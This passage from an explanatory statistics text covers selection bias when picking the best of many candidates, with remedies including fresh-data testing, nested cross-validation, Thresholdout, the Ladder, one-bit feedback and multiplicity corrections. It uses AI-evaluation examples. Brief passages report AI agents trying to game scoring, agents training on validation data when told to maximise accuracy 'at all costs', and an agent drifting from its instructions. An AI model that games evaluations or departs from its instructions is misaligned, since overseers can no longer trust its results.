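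Chen and colleagues state that these figures are "biased upwards" because each is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. The benchmarks averaged about 200 questions, which gives a standard error of at most 3.5 points on a typical one. If the untrained model scored 50 percent, 3.5 points is 7 percent of the remaining distance to a perfect score, and averaging over four benchmarks halves this to 3.5 percent. If all 150 methods were equally good and their errors were independent, the best result would be inflated by 2.65 standard errors, or roughly 9 percentage points. Shared questions and real differences between methods would reduce this. Luck could therefore account for a noticeable part of the 26 percent for sycophancy, but only a small part of the 96 percent.

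For each failure, the researchers also kept one benchmark that the agents never saw. The top method from the search beat the untrained model on this benchmark for all ten failures. If the methods had no real effect, that would happen about one time in a thousand. This is strong evidence that the methods work beyond the benchmarks the agents optimised, although a method can beat the untrained model and still lose part of its original gain.

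Chen and colleagues chose which of the leading methods to test further by taking the best score on the held-out benchmark, which made that benchmark a selection set too. The chosen methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, but this was tested on the same benchmark. The result is therefore evidence that the methods transfer to larger models, but not an unbiased measure of how well they work there.

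Petri, an automated audit, was a cleaner test because it was not used to choose these methods. An AI model invents new scenarios, talks to the target model and scores its worst behaviour. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model on almost every type of failure and conversation length. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the gains did not generalise. More questions from that benchmark would reduce the role of luck in selection but would not reveal that the method works only on that kind of question.

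The agents also had to avoid damaging the models' general abilities, but the check was coarse. A benchmark score usually had to drop by more than 11 to 13 points to disqualify a method. All ten winning methods lowered scores for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. In both Anthropic studies, some agents also tried to game the scoring, and the researchers excluded the attempts they detected.

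In the August study, an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 also tested over 50 sets of training data on a production-grade model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best set closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the released model. Because the agent searched on the model it was trying to improve, its method didn't have to transfer from a smaller one, as it did in the April trial. But here Petri's scores guided the search, so the 65 percent is the best of many noisy results and probably somewhat too high.

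## Testing the winner on data the search never used

The simplest way to remove selection luck is to score the winner once on fresh data. After choosing the best of twenty jailbreak prompts, the tester runs that prompt alone on 100 new harmful requests from the same source. The luck that helped it win came from the old requests and doesn't carry over to the new ones. If the prompt's true attack success rate is 10 percent, its new score will average 10 percent however many prompts the tester tried and however similar they were, so the tester doesn't need to know the number of candidates.

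The new score is unbiased but still noisy. With 100 requests, its 95 percent interval extends about 6 points on either side. Narrowing that to 2 points takes about 860 requests. Only one prompt needs this test, so it takes less than half as many evaluations as the 2,000 used in the search.

Holding out data for the final test is a bigger drawback when nobody can collect more. If the commuter analyst holds out 500 of the 1,000 commuters, the noise in each model's average score during the search grows by about 40 percent, so the search more often picks a worse model. Holding out only 100 hardly affects the search but makes the final test much less precise.

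### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation gets around this trade-off by letting every commuter serve in both roles at different times. With five groups, it works as follows.

1. Divide the 1,000 commuters into five groups of 200 and set one group aside.
2. Run the whole search on the other 800, using ordinary cross-validation within the 800 to score all twenty specifications.
3. Fit the winning specification to the 800 and score it on the 200.
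4. Repeat with each of the other groups set aside, and average the five scores.
5. Run the search once more on all 1,000 commuters to get the model to use.

Cawley and Talbot argue that model selection is part of fitting a model, so the analyst has to repeat it for every new sample. A common mistake is to choose the variables using all the data and then cross-validate only the final model. *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation* explains that cross-validation then can't measure the effect of the selection, because the selection happened outside it. All 1,000 commuters, including the 200 meant for testing, have already influenced the choice of variables.

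The five searches may choose five different specifications, so the average score describes the search procedure, not any one model. The average tends to understate performance slightly because each search used data from only 800 commuters. Cawley and Talbot still think the procedure is the right thing to compare, since they found that overfitting during selection can affect performance as much as the choice of learning algorithm.

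The method multiplies computing time by roughly the number of outer groups. That is practical for a program like Delphos, whose 34-minute search could run five times in under three hours. But the five scores don't give a reliable standard error, because any two of the searches share three-quarters of their data.

### What happens when the result feeds back

A held-out set no longer guarantees a fair estimate of accuracy on new data once its results influence the next candidate. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 20,000 items, each with a random label and 10,000 variables unrelated to it, and split the items equally into training and held-out sets. A simulated analyst kept variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and exceeded a small threshold in each, then built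 a classifier in which up to 500 of these variables voted on each label. No classifier could be more than 50 percent accurate on new data, but this one scored over 63 percent on both sets.

The size of the error comes from adding up many small chance correlations. About 5 percent of the variables, or 500, pass the check by chance. Each has a correlation of only about 0.015 with the held-out labels, which is useless alone. Summed over 500 variables, this gives a signal of about 7.6 against noise of √500, or 22.4. A normal variable with that ratio of mean to standard deviation is positive 63 percent of the time.

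If the analyst had fixed k models before seeing any held-out score, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality would limit the damage. For scores between 0 and 1, the chance that any of the k scores is wrong by more than ε is at most

2k × exp(−2ε²n)

where n is the number of held-out items. With 50 models and 5,000 items, all the scores are within 2.8 points of the truth with 95 percent probability. But if each model depends on earlier scores, k has to include every model the analyst might have built after any possible sequence of scores. This is the forking-paths problem again, and the number of paths can be enormous.

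### Reusing a held-out set

Telling the analyst less can reduce the number of paths. Thresholdout, a method from Dwork and colleagues, puts a program between the analyst and the held-out set. The analyst can use the training data freely. When the analyst submits a model, the program compares its average score on the two sets. If the difference is below a threshold plus random noise, the program returns the training score. Otherwise it returns the held-out score plus noise and subtracts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, the program stops returning scores.

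Suppose T is 4 points. If a model scores 82 percent on the training set and 80 percent on the held-out set, the analyst will usually get 82 back and learn only that the two scores roughly agree. If the scores are 90 and 80, the analyst will get about 80 back and use up one unit of the budget. The noise limits how much any single held-out item can affect the answers, a property called differential privacy. This makes it hard for the analyst to fit a model to particular held-out items.

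For m questions, an error of at most τ and a failure probability of β, the required number of held-out items is, up to a constant,

n = (ln(m/β)/τ²) × min{B, √(B × ln(ln(m/β)/τ))}

The part before the multiplication sign is the amount of data that m questions fixed in advance would need. The rest is the factor by which that amount grows when the analyst uses earlier answers to choose later questions, and it depends mainly on how many overfitted models the program must catch. An analyst can therefore ask a huge number of questions as long as few of them reveal overfitting.

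The omitted constant is very large. For 1,000 questions, a budget of 10, an error of 5 points and a 5 percent chance of failure, the theorem calls for about 70 million items, compared with about 2,100 if the questions were fixed in advance. Dwork and colleagues didn't intend the theorem's settings for direct use. With more practical settings and 10,000 held-out items, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting in their noise experiment. When they made 20 of the variables informative, the analyst could still find a good classifier with Thresholdout.

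Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, solved a narrower problem that needs less data. A competition leaderboard doesn't have to give an accurate score for every submission, only for the best one so far. The Ladder keeps the lowest published error rate, R, and a step size, η. When a new submission has an error rate of L on the held-out set, the rule is

if L < R − η, publish L rounded to the nearest multiple of η, and make that the new R

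otherwise, publish the old R again

If the step is 1 point and the best published error rate is 20 percent, a submission with an error rate of 19.5 percent receives a score of 20, and one with 17.8 percent receives 18. The participant never sees small differences, which are the most likely to be luck.

Since error rates lie between 0 and 1, the published rate can fall by a full step only about 1/η times. This limits the number of possible feedback histories, and Hoeffding's inequality can then cover them all. With a suitable step size, k submissions and n items, the error in the published best score is at most of the order of

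(ln(kn)/n)^(1/3)

Blum and Hardt also proved that no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(ln k/n), even when the submissions are fixed in advance.

An ordinary leaderboard can do much worse. Blum and Hardt describe an attack in which a participant submits random labels many times, keeps the submissions that score above 50 percent, and combines them by majority vote. With n = 4,000 labels and k = 1,000 random submissions, the combined entry would score about 61 percent, although its expected accuracy on new data would still be 50 percent. The leaderboard's error grows with √(k/n), while the Ladder's grows with the logarithm of k. In their simulations of a stronger version of the attack, the Ladder's error was no larger than expected from the best of k random entries.

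They also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality, using a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size. This version publishes a new score only when the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference. The rankings hardly changed, and the few swaps among the top ten were not statistically significant. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the result mainly shows that the Ladder does little harm when it isn't needed.

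The bound assumes that each participant has a single account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A team of AI agents that share their results would cause the same problem if each agent had its own Ladder, so the team should use a single Ladder.

### Agents that learn only whether they improved

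In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) reduced the feedback to a single bit. After each attempt, a Claude Opus agent learned only whether its new model had beaten its best one so far on a validation set. As in AIRA2, the agent could not see the validation data.

This makes it possible to count the feedback histories. Suppose the agent may test 50 models and must stop after seven improvements. The first model always counts as an improvement because there is nothing to beat. The positions of the other six among the remaining 49 attempts determine which model is the seventh improvement, once the training data and the agent's random choices are fixed. There are 13,983,816 ways to choose 6 positions from 49, so there are at most that many possible models. Hoeffding's inequality then gives

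margin = √(ln(2N/δ) / 2n)

where N is the number of possible models, n is the number of validation items and δ is the allowed chance of failure. Bertran and colleagues divide a 5 percent chance of failure equally among the seven improvements, so δ is 0.05/7, or about 0.007. With 5,000 items, the logarithm is 22.1 and the margin is √(22.1/10,000), or 4.7 points.

The margin is 2.4 points for the first model, before any feedback, and widens with each improvement. For 50 models fixed in advance, the margin would be 2.8 points. If the agent saw the exact accuracy of every attempt, the same counting argument would give a margin of about 20 points for the last model. The limits on attempts and improvements must be in place before the agent starts, because choosing them afterwards to get a narrow margin would be another form of selection.

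A calculation designed for right-or-wrong scores gives narrower intervals when accuracy is far from 50 percent. For an image classifier with about 94 percent accuracy, the interval extends 2.5 points below the measured score and 2.0 points above it, instead of the 4.7 points.

Bertran and colleagues tried one-bit feedback on eight datasets, including census records, film reviews, images and text. On all eight, agents given this feedback did as well on held-out data as agents that saw numerical scores, or slightly better. On the five classification datasets, the validation and held-out scores differed by at most 1.9 points, always within the calculated margin. Agents apparently don't need exact scores to make progress on tasks like these, where useful changes often have large effects.

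### Reproducing a strategy from 32 tokens

A separate experiment, in which the agents saw numerical scores, tested whether their successful strategies were simple enough to describe briefly. Whenever an agent found a better model, a second agent summarised its strategy in at most 32 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. A third agent received only this summary, the training data and some starter code. It matched the original validation performance to within 5 percent for 38 of 41 models. Without the summary, it recovered only the performance of the first attempt.

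The theory behind this resembles the theory behind one-bit feedback. A short message can describe only a limited number of strategies, so a model built from it can't depend much on the quirks of the validation set. However, the formal guarantee is weak. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation items, a 32-token message gives a margin of about 20 points, and the guarantee applies only to the reproduced model. The experiment is better evidence of how agents usually find good models than of how well any one model will perform.

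Bertran and colleagues then provoked overfitting by giving agents direct access to the validation data and telling them to "maximize validation accuracy at all costs". On several tasks, they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10 percent better than the held-out result, often because the agent had trained on validation examples. Agents working from 128-token summaries reproduced none of these 38 results, but they reproduced 58 of the other 64.

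That makes failed reproduction a promising warning sign for blatant overfitting. Because the tolerance was 5 percent, the experiment doesn't show that it would catch a search whose score was only a few points too high through luck. A model may also have seen validation items during its original training, in which case short messages and one-bit feedback wouldn't limit the information it already has about them.

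### Why heavily used benchmarks have held up

These results fit an older finding that models overfit to benchmarks less than worst-case theory allows. For example, the ranking of models hardly changed on the image test sets that Recht and colleagues rebuilt. Also in 2019, Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final results in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and, according to Bertran and colleagues, found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

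The theory assumes an analyst who may use every score in the most damaging way, as in the majority-vote attack, but most researchers don't do that. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who only check whether a new model is clearly better than the last are already using something close to the Ladder. Competing models also tend to make the same mistakes, so one is less likely to win by luck. Bertran and colleagues offer another explanation, that successful strategies are usually short lists of familiar choices.

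None of this guarantees that the next benchmark will hold up. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet have test sets of 10,000 images or more, and researchers' improvements on them were often large. In a safety evaluation, researchers may be comparing mitigations that differ by 2 points on a test of 100 requests. Bertran and colleagues also cite a 2025 reanalysis by Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, which found that overfitting while tuning a model's settings is common and usually mild, but sometimes bad enough that the selected settings are worse than the defaults.

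### Scoring the tuning procedure

A developer who plans to tune prompts repeatedly may want to know how well the tuning procedure performs on average, as well as how good one prompt is. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called SIREN for part of this problem. SIREN starts after a tuner has finished and produced a shortlist of candidates, which then stays fixed. Using a separate pool of test items, it repeats the following steps, ten times in the main experiments.

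1. Split the pool randomly in half.
2. Score every candidate on one half and convert the scores into weights, with higher scores getting more weight.
3. Calculate the weighted average of the candidates' scores on the other half.

The final estimate is the average over the ten splits. To calculate its uncertainty, SIREN randomly reweights the test items 2,000 times. An item may affect the weights in one split and the evaluation in another, and the reweighting accounts for both effects without rerunning the tuner.

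Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on the maths and law questions in MMLU-Pro. For each subject, they used eleven open-weight models, four computing budgets and two tuners (random search and DSPy, a program that optimises prompts), which gave 176 combinations in total. The table shows how far three kinds of report were from a common reference, in percentage points. The single-split method picks the winner on one half of the pool and scores it on the other.

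| Subject and tuner | Best score on the whole pool | Winner on a single split | SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, random search | +3.06 | +1.48 | −0.01 |
| Maths, DSPy | +1.43 | −0.37 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.73 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.43 | −0.20 |

In 167 of the 176 combinations, SIREN also matched the reference on whether tuning had beaten the default prompt, while the best score did so in 109.

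Much of the difference in these figures comes from the choice of reference, so they are weaker evidence of a winner's curse than they look. Zhang and colleagues calculated the reference by applying SIREN's own weighting rule to 100,000 random splits of the same scores, so SIREN was almost bound to come close to it. The rule also gives all candidates nearly equal weights. A candidate's weight is proportional to exp(score), with accuracy written as a fraction, so one with 40 percent accuracy gets only about 10 percent more weight than one with 30 percent. The reference is therefore close to the average of the shortlist, and a good winner should beat it even without any luck.

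A further analysis by Zhang and colleagues also suggests that most of the 1 to 3 points in the table reflect different targets rather than selection luck. When they compared each method with its own target on fresh data, the average error was 0.22 points for the best score and 0.24 for SIREN. Both were right about the default prompt in 165 of the 176 combinations.

SIREN uses soft weights because its confidence intervals require a selection rule that changes smoothly with the scores. In a simulation with nearly tied candidates, its 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value 89.8 percent of the time when the method always picked the top scorer, and 93.7 to 96.0 percent of the time with soft weights. But a developer will normally deploy the top scorer rather than choose at random from the shortlist in proportion to the weights, so a fresh test of the chosen prompt is more useful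 to them. SIREN's guarantee also doesn't cover variation in the tuner, which might produce a different shortlist from different data. Measuring that variation requires rerunning the tuner, as nested cross-validation does.

### Flaws that survive a random split

As the refugee simulation showed, a random split doesn't remove errors that both halves share. Bastani and colleagues also give a simpler example of a model that predicts the outcome of any treatment level between 0 and 1. Suppose the true benefit rises steadily until the level reaches 0.99, then falls to zero at 1. A straight line through the origin fits almost all of this range very well, but it puts the best level at 1, where the predicted benefit is 99.5 percent of the maximum and the true benefit is zero.

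Fitting a second line to a separate half of the data doesn't help, because it will be nearly the same line with the same mistake. More data won't help either. A more flexible model can avoid this mistake, but analysts usually restrict such models to prevent overfitting, and Bastani and colleagues show that these restrictions can produce similar shared errors.

The mistake comes from judging a decision by a model's predictions instead of real outcomes. Bastani and colleagues found that 53 of 55 *Management Science* papers reporting gains from data-driven decisions did this. If past decisions were random with known probabilities, an analyst can instead use real outcomes from the held-out cases where the past decision matched the proposed one, weighting each by the inverse of the match's probability. This estimate is valid even if the predictive model is wrong, but it can be very noisy. An AI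 grader that wrongly marks certain harmful answers as safe creates the same problem. If a search finds prompts that produce such answers, the grader will make the same mistake on fresh requests.

A random split can also fail when related items end up in both halves. The guarantees for Thresholdout and the Ladder assume independent items. If a tester writes five paraphrases of each of 100 harmful requests and splits all 500 at random, most requests will appear in both halves, and a prompt that won by luck on one paraphrase will probably do well on the others. The tester should keep all five paraphrases in the same half, as the Swissmetro split seems to have done with each respondent's nine choices.

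Keeping them together removes the leak but doesn't make the paraphrases independent. If the results for paraphrases of one request have a correlation of 0.5, the 500 items give as much information as about 167 independent ones, so the margin of error should be calculated from the smaller number.

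## Adjusting for the number of specifications tried

Fresh data are not always available. Someone who has studied a century of share prices can't collect another century, so they have to judge the winning specification on the same data they used to select it. A multiplicity adjustment accounts for the search by raising the threshold for significance, or widening the confidence intervals, as the number of specifications tried increases.

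### Four simple rules

Suppose a tester compares five mitigations with an unprotected model and gets p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.038 and 0.300. Four are below 0.05. But if none of the mitigations worked and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at that threshold would still be 23 percent (1 − 0.95^5). This chance is called the familywise error rate.

The table applies four common rules to the example. N is the number of tests and α is the error rate the tester will accept, here 5 percent.

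| Rule | Condition for significance | Arithmetic | Mitigations that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | p ≤ α/N | 0.05/5 = 0.01 | 1 |
| Šidák | p ≤ 1 − (1 − α)^(1/N) | 1 − 0.95^(1/5) = 0.0102 | 1 |
| Holm | jth smallest p ≤ α/(N − j + 1), stopping at the first failure | 0.004 ≤ 0.05/5 and 0.011 ≤ 0.05/4, but 0.020 > 0.05/3 | 2 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | Find the largest j for which the jth smallest p ≤ jα/N, and accept the j smallest | 0.038 ≤ 4 × 0.05/5 = 0.04 | 4 |

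Bonferroni, Šidák and Holm all limit the familywise error rate, which is the chance of at least one false positive. Bonferroni works however the tests are related, because this chance is never more than the sum of the individual tests' chances of a false positive. Šidák is Lovell's rule solved for the threshold, and it is exact when the tests are independent. Holm gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never finds fewer significant results, so it is the better choice for a set of p-values.

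Benjamini-Hochberg limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results it accepts. It works well for picking several mitigations to study further, when one ineffective mitigation among many does little harm, but it is less suitable for a report that rests on one winner. White (2000) chose the stricter kind of control in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping* because the aim was to select the model that appeared best and use it.

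### Near-copies and the reality check

None of these rules accounts for how similar the candidates are. *Stepwise Multiple Testing as Formalized Data Snooping* (Romano and Wolf, 2005) gives the extreme case in which every test has the same p-value. If the five mitigations were one mitigation under five names, the right threshold would be 5 percent, but Bonferroni would still set it at 1 percent. Automated searches produce many near-copies, such as two specifications that differ only in whether cost enters as a logarithm.

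White's reality check estimates the effect of this similarity from the data. It tests whether the best candidate really beats a benchmark.

1. Choose a benchmark, such as a forecast that always predicts the average return.
2. For each candidate and each day, subtract the benchmark's score from the candidate's score. Average these differences over the n days to get the candidate's lead, d.
3. Take the largest lead and multiply it by √n. Call the result V.
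4. Draw n days at random from the original days, with repeats, and use the same draw for every candidate. Calculate each candidate's new lead, d*, and then V* = √n × the largest value of (d* − d).
5. Repeat step 4 several hundred times. The p-value is the share of V* values that are larger than V.

Subtracting d in step 4 removes each candidate's measured advantage, so V* shows how far ahead the best candidate would get by luck if all of them were only as good as the benchmark. Because every candidate gets the same draw of days, nearly identical candidates rise and fall together and add little to the maximum. For time series, White draws blocks of consecutive days, which preserves the dependence between one day and the next.

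White tried the reality check on 3,654 models that forecast daily returns on the S&P 500 share index, each using three of 29 technical indicators. Over 758 days, the best model predicted the market's direction correctly 54.7 percent of the time, compared with 50.8 percent for the benchmark. Its p-value was 0.0036 when it was treated as the only model tried, and 0.204 under the reality check, which accounts for all 3,654.

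A Bonferroni correction would multiply 0.0036 by 3,654 and give 13, which is uninformative because a p-value can't exceed 1. Under Šidák's formula, roughly 60 independent models would turn 0.0036 into 0.204, so the 3,654 models seem to be equivalent to far fewer independent tests.

### A trading rule that lost its significance

*Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap* (Sullivan, Timmermann and White, 1999) applied the reality check to 7,846 trading rules based on past prices and volume, using staying out of the market as the benchmark. On S&P 500 futures from 1984 to 1996, the best rule earned 9.4 percent a year and had a p-value of 0.042 when tested on its own. Adjusting for the other rules raised the p-value to 0.908. If none of the rules were better than the benchmark, the best of them would still do at least this well about nine times in ten.

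Sullivan and colleagues included rules that earlier researchers had never tested. Investors had been trying rules for a century, and only those that happened to do well reached the textbooks. A researcher who tests only a few famous rules therefore relies on the results of a search that nobody recorded.

Some rules that survived the adjustment still did poorly on later data. On the Dow Jones index from 1897 to 1986, the best rule compared each day's price with its five-day average and earned 18.7 percent a year, with an adjusted p-value below 0.002. Over the next ten years it earned 2.8 percent a year, which was not significant even without adjustment. Selection luck is unlikely to explain such a strong result over 90 years. The market may have changed, and some of the historical profit may have depended on trading at closing prices that were already out of date. When Sullivan and colleagues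 delayed every trade by a day, the best rule over the whole century earned 7.8 percent a year instead of 17.2.

### Two refinements

Peter Hansen (2003), in *Asymptotic Tests of Composite Hypotheses*, found that adding poor and irrelevant models to the reality check makes it harder for a good one to pass. (He is not the Hansen who commented on Hoover and Perez's algorithm.) One cause is that step 4 treats every candidate as if it were as good as the benchmark, even those that are clearly worse. The other is that the leads are not standardised, so a poor candidate with a highly variable lead can often produce the largest V*.

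Hansen's test for superior predictive ability, published in 2005, fixes both problems. It divides each lead by its standard error, and it no longer treats a candidate as equal to the benchmark if the candidate trails by more than √(2 ln ln n) standard errors. With White's 758 days as n, that cut-off is about 1.9.

White's and Hansen's tests show only whether the best candidate beats the benchmark. Romano and Wolf's method also identifies other candidates that do. It works in rounds, like Holm's method, but also allows for near-copies among the candidates. It uses resampling to find a cut-off that the largest lead would exceed by luck only 5 percent of the time, and accepts every candidate above it. It then removes those candidates and calculates a new cut-off for the rest. With fewer candidates left, the new cut-off is usually lower, so more may pass. The process stops when a round accepts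 no candidates.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

The reality check needs the daily scores of every candidate. The deflated Sharpe ratio of Bailey and López de Prado (2014) needs much less and can be applied to one reported figure. A Sharpe ratio is an investment's average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the standard deviation of its returns. The method compares the reported ratio, SR, with the ratio that the best of N worthless strategies would reach on average:

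SR₀ = s × [0.423 × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + 0.577 × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(2.718N))]

Here s is the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across trials, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve. The part in square brackets approximates m(N), so SR₀ is the inflation formula for equally good candidates applied to Sharpe ratios. The deflated ratio is then

DSR = Φ((SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 1)/4 × SR²))

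where T is the number of returns. Skewness and kurtosis describe how lopsided and how prone to extremes the returns are. The result works like one minus a p-value, so 0.95 or more counts as good evidence of skill.

*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) tested trading strategies on 139 days of data after a project had logged 545 trials. The formula gives a hurdle of 0.26 a day, or about 4 on the annual scale that investors normally use, and none of the strategies came close. The short test period affects the hurdle more than the exact number of trials does. A later exploratory study brought the log to 1,620 trials, which would raise the hurdle only to about 0.29.

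Bailey, Borwein and colleagues use the same reasoning to argue that an investor with five years of daily data should try no more than 45 variations of a strategy. The standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio over five years is about 1/√5, or 0.45, and m(45) is about 2.2, so the best of 45 worthless variations will show a ratio of about 1 on average.

Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, built this correction into a language-model agent that designs trading strategies. Every evaluation goes through one program that logs the strategy, and N comes from that log. None of the agent's strategies survived the full evaluation, in searches of up to 100 candidates. Gencay also planted a strategy that secretly used future prices. The deflation test doesn't detect leaked data, and the strategy passed easily because its Sharpe ratio of 35 was too high for any plausible number of trials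 to produce by luck.

### Charging for the size of the menu

Other corrections build the search into the fit criterion. AIC adds 2 for each parameter whether the analyst chose it from 3 variables or 3,000. The risk inflation criterion, which Dean Foster and Edward George proposed in 1994, makes the charge depend on the number of variables available, p:

RIC = −2LL + 2k ln p

The extended BIC, proposed by Jiahua Chen and Zehua Chen in 2008, adds a charge to BIC for the number of ways to choose k variables from p:

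EBIC = −2LL + k ln n + 2g ln C(p, k)

C(p, k) is the number of ways to choose k variables from p, and the analyst sets g between 0 and 1. Ordinary BIC treats every specification as equally plausible before seeing the data. With 100 variables, there are 100 specifications with one variable and 4,950 with two, so BIC implicitly favours the larger size. Setting g to 1 gives each size the same total weight.

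The table returns to the search for the best of 100 useless, uncorrelated variables, with 1,000 observations.

| Criterion | Charge for the first variable | Chance that at least one useless variable passes |
|---|---|---|
| AIC | 2.0 | Over 99.9% |
| BIC | 6.9 | 58% |
| RIC | 9.2 | 21% |
| EBIC with g = 1 | 16.1 | 0.6% |

The stricter criteria also reject more variables that have real but weak effects. RIC is a compromise aimed at prediction. It limits how much worse the chosen model can predict than one built by someone who knew the right variables. EBIC aims to find the true set of variables. Both require the researcher to list the candidate variables in advance.

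### Candidates possible, tried and effectively distinct

Delphos could have built about 52 million specifications for the Swissmetro survey. It tried 1,094, and many of those were nearly the same. N could therefore be the number of possible specifications, the number tried, or the smaller number that were meaningfully different, and the corrections don't all use the same one.

| Correction | What it needs |
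|---|---|
| Bonferroni, Šidák, Holm, Benjamini-Hochberg | The number tried, if the list was fixed in advance |
| Reality check and its refinements | The score of every listed candidate on every observation |
| Deflated Sharpe ratio | The number effectively distinct, and how much their scores vary |
| RIC and EBIC | The number of variables on the menu |
| A single test on fresh data | No count |

Correcting for the number of specifications tried isn't enough when earlier results decide what the search tries next. In Blum and Hardt's majority-vote attack, submission 1,001 was a worthless combined entry that scored about 61 percent on 4,000 labels, 14 standard errors above 50 percent. Bonferroni with N = 1,001 would require only 3.9 standard errors. The correction would fail even with a complete search log, because the last submission was built from the scores of the others. The reality check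 would fail for the same reason if it treated the logged entries as a fixed list.

Bonferroni works for an adaptive search if N includes every candidate the search could have reached. The threshold rises slowly with N. A two-sided test at the 5 percent level requires an estimate at least 3.0 standard errors from zero with 20 candidates, 4.1 with 1,094 and 6.1 with 52 million. Detecting the same effect with 52 million candidates takes about four times as much data as with 20. When the effect is large, an analyst can use a generous upper limit for N and still detect it.

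A language-model agent that writes code has no such limit. In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, Shin (2026) had an agent run three searches for a better way to combine economists' growth forecasts, logging 661 experiments in total. The instructions told the agent to tune one method without combining it with others, but it switched to different methods as progress slowed, so the instructions didn't accurately describe the set of methods it tried. The winning method from each search beat the simple average of the forecasts on the search data, and two of the three still did on later data. The third method's error was 19 percent smaller than the simple average's on the search data but 9 percent larger on the later data. Shin recommends keeping a full log but warns that it can't replace formal inference after selection.

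One solution is to limit the feedback, as Bertran and colleagues did, and count the possible feedback histories instead of the possible programs. Another is to repeat the entire search on data that contain nothing to find. For Delphos, an analyst could simulate choices from a simple benchmark model, run the agent on each simulated dataset, and see how often the winning specification beats the benchmark by at least as much as the winner did on the real data. This accounts for adaptive choices and near-identical specifications without having to count specifications. At 34 minutes a run, 500 repetitions would take about 280 hours on one machine.

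Estimating the number of effectively distinct candidates is also difficult. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) estimates it from the correlations between the settings tried. *Learning low-frequency temporal patterns for quantitative trading* (2020) describes a method that groups similar strategies into clusters and counts the clusters. The choice of estimate can change the conclusion. *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) reduced 2,304 trials to nine clusters. The reported monthly Sharpe ratio was 0.09 over 179 months, the hurdle was 0.11 and the deflated ratio was 0.40. The deflated ratio would have been about 0.88 if there had been only one trial, and about 0.02 if all 2,304 trials had been counted as independent with the same spread of scores.

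The count of nine is probably too low, since similar candidates still differ by luck, and the count of 2,304 is too high. *VST* (2026) also overcounts, treating 852 correlated portfolios as independent, but it calls the resulting hurdle an upper bound. A better estimate of N is unnecessary when a strategy clears the upper bound, or when it fails even with the lowest plausible count, as the asset-allocation strategy did.

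### Small AI evaluations

Tests of AI systems often have fewer than 100 items, and some of the methods above are unreliable at that size. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) compared corrections in simulations of AI evaluation data and built the recommended ones into a software package called evalstats. The recommendations cover tests with 15 to 100 items in which every model or prompt answers the same items.

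For p-values, Arawjo recommends Romano and Wolf's method when there are at least 30 items. With fewer, the resampling becomes unstable, so Arawjo recommends Juliet Shaffer's procedure, which improves on Holm's when the tester compares every pair of candidates. For example, five prompts make ten pairs. If one pair truly differs, at most six of the other nine can be ties, because a prompt can't equal two prompts that differ from each other. So after the first significant result, Shaffer's threshold is 0.05/6 instead of Holm's 0.05/9.

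Arawjo recommends the Šidák correction for confidence intervals that should all be correct at once 95 percent of the time. With ten comparisons, each interval needs a confidence level of 0.95^(1/10), or 99.5 percent, which makes it about 43 percent wider than an ordinary 95 percent interval if the errors are normal. Bonferroni is valid but unnecessarily strict, because shared items make the comparisons strongly dependent. Arawjo also advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items, since most versions were too narrow.

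These corrections cover only the results the tester enters. If a developer tried fifty prompts and put the best five in the spreadsheet, the software would correct for five. The corrections also require valid p-values, and Arawjo found that scores from an AI judge can produce many false positives even when the judge agrees closely with human raters.

No correction can make up for a very small test with a very large number of comparisons. Arawjo gives the example of 8 models and 5 prompts, which make 40 combinations and 780 pairs. Under a Bonferroni correction, each p-value would have to be below 0.000064. To reach that level in an exact sign test on 30 pass-or-fail items, one combination would have to pass at least 15 items that the other failed, even if there were no reversals (items that only the other passed). If the tester chose one combination in advance as the benchmark and compared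 the other 39 with it, 11 such items with no reversals would be enough.

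## Estimating the winner's true score from the selected one

A multiplicity adjustment makes it harder for a winner to count as significant, but it leaves the winner's inflated score unchanged. A tester who can't collect fresh requests can still estimate how well the best of twenty jailbreak prompts really works, either by calculating how far its score is likely to be off or by pulling that score toward the scores of the other prompts. If an automated agent did the search, the tester can also rerun the agent to see how much its choice depended on the results.

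### How a winning score is distributed

Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024), in *Inference on Winners*, use the fact that a winning score must be higher than the other scores. Suppose a tester tries two prompts, each on its own sample of 100 harmful requests. Prompt A works on 55 percent and prompt B on 50 percent, each with a standard error of about 5 points.

If the tester had planned to report prompt A all along, A's measured rate would have followed a normal distribution around its true rate. But the tester reports A only because it beat B, which rules out every rate below 50 percent. The reported rate therefore follows a truncated normal distribution, and more than half of that distribution lies above the true rate.

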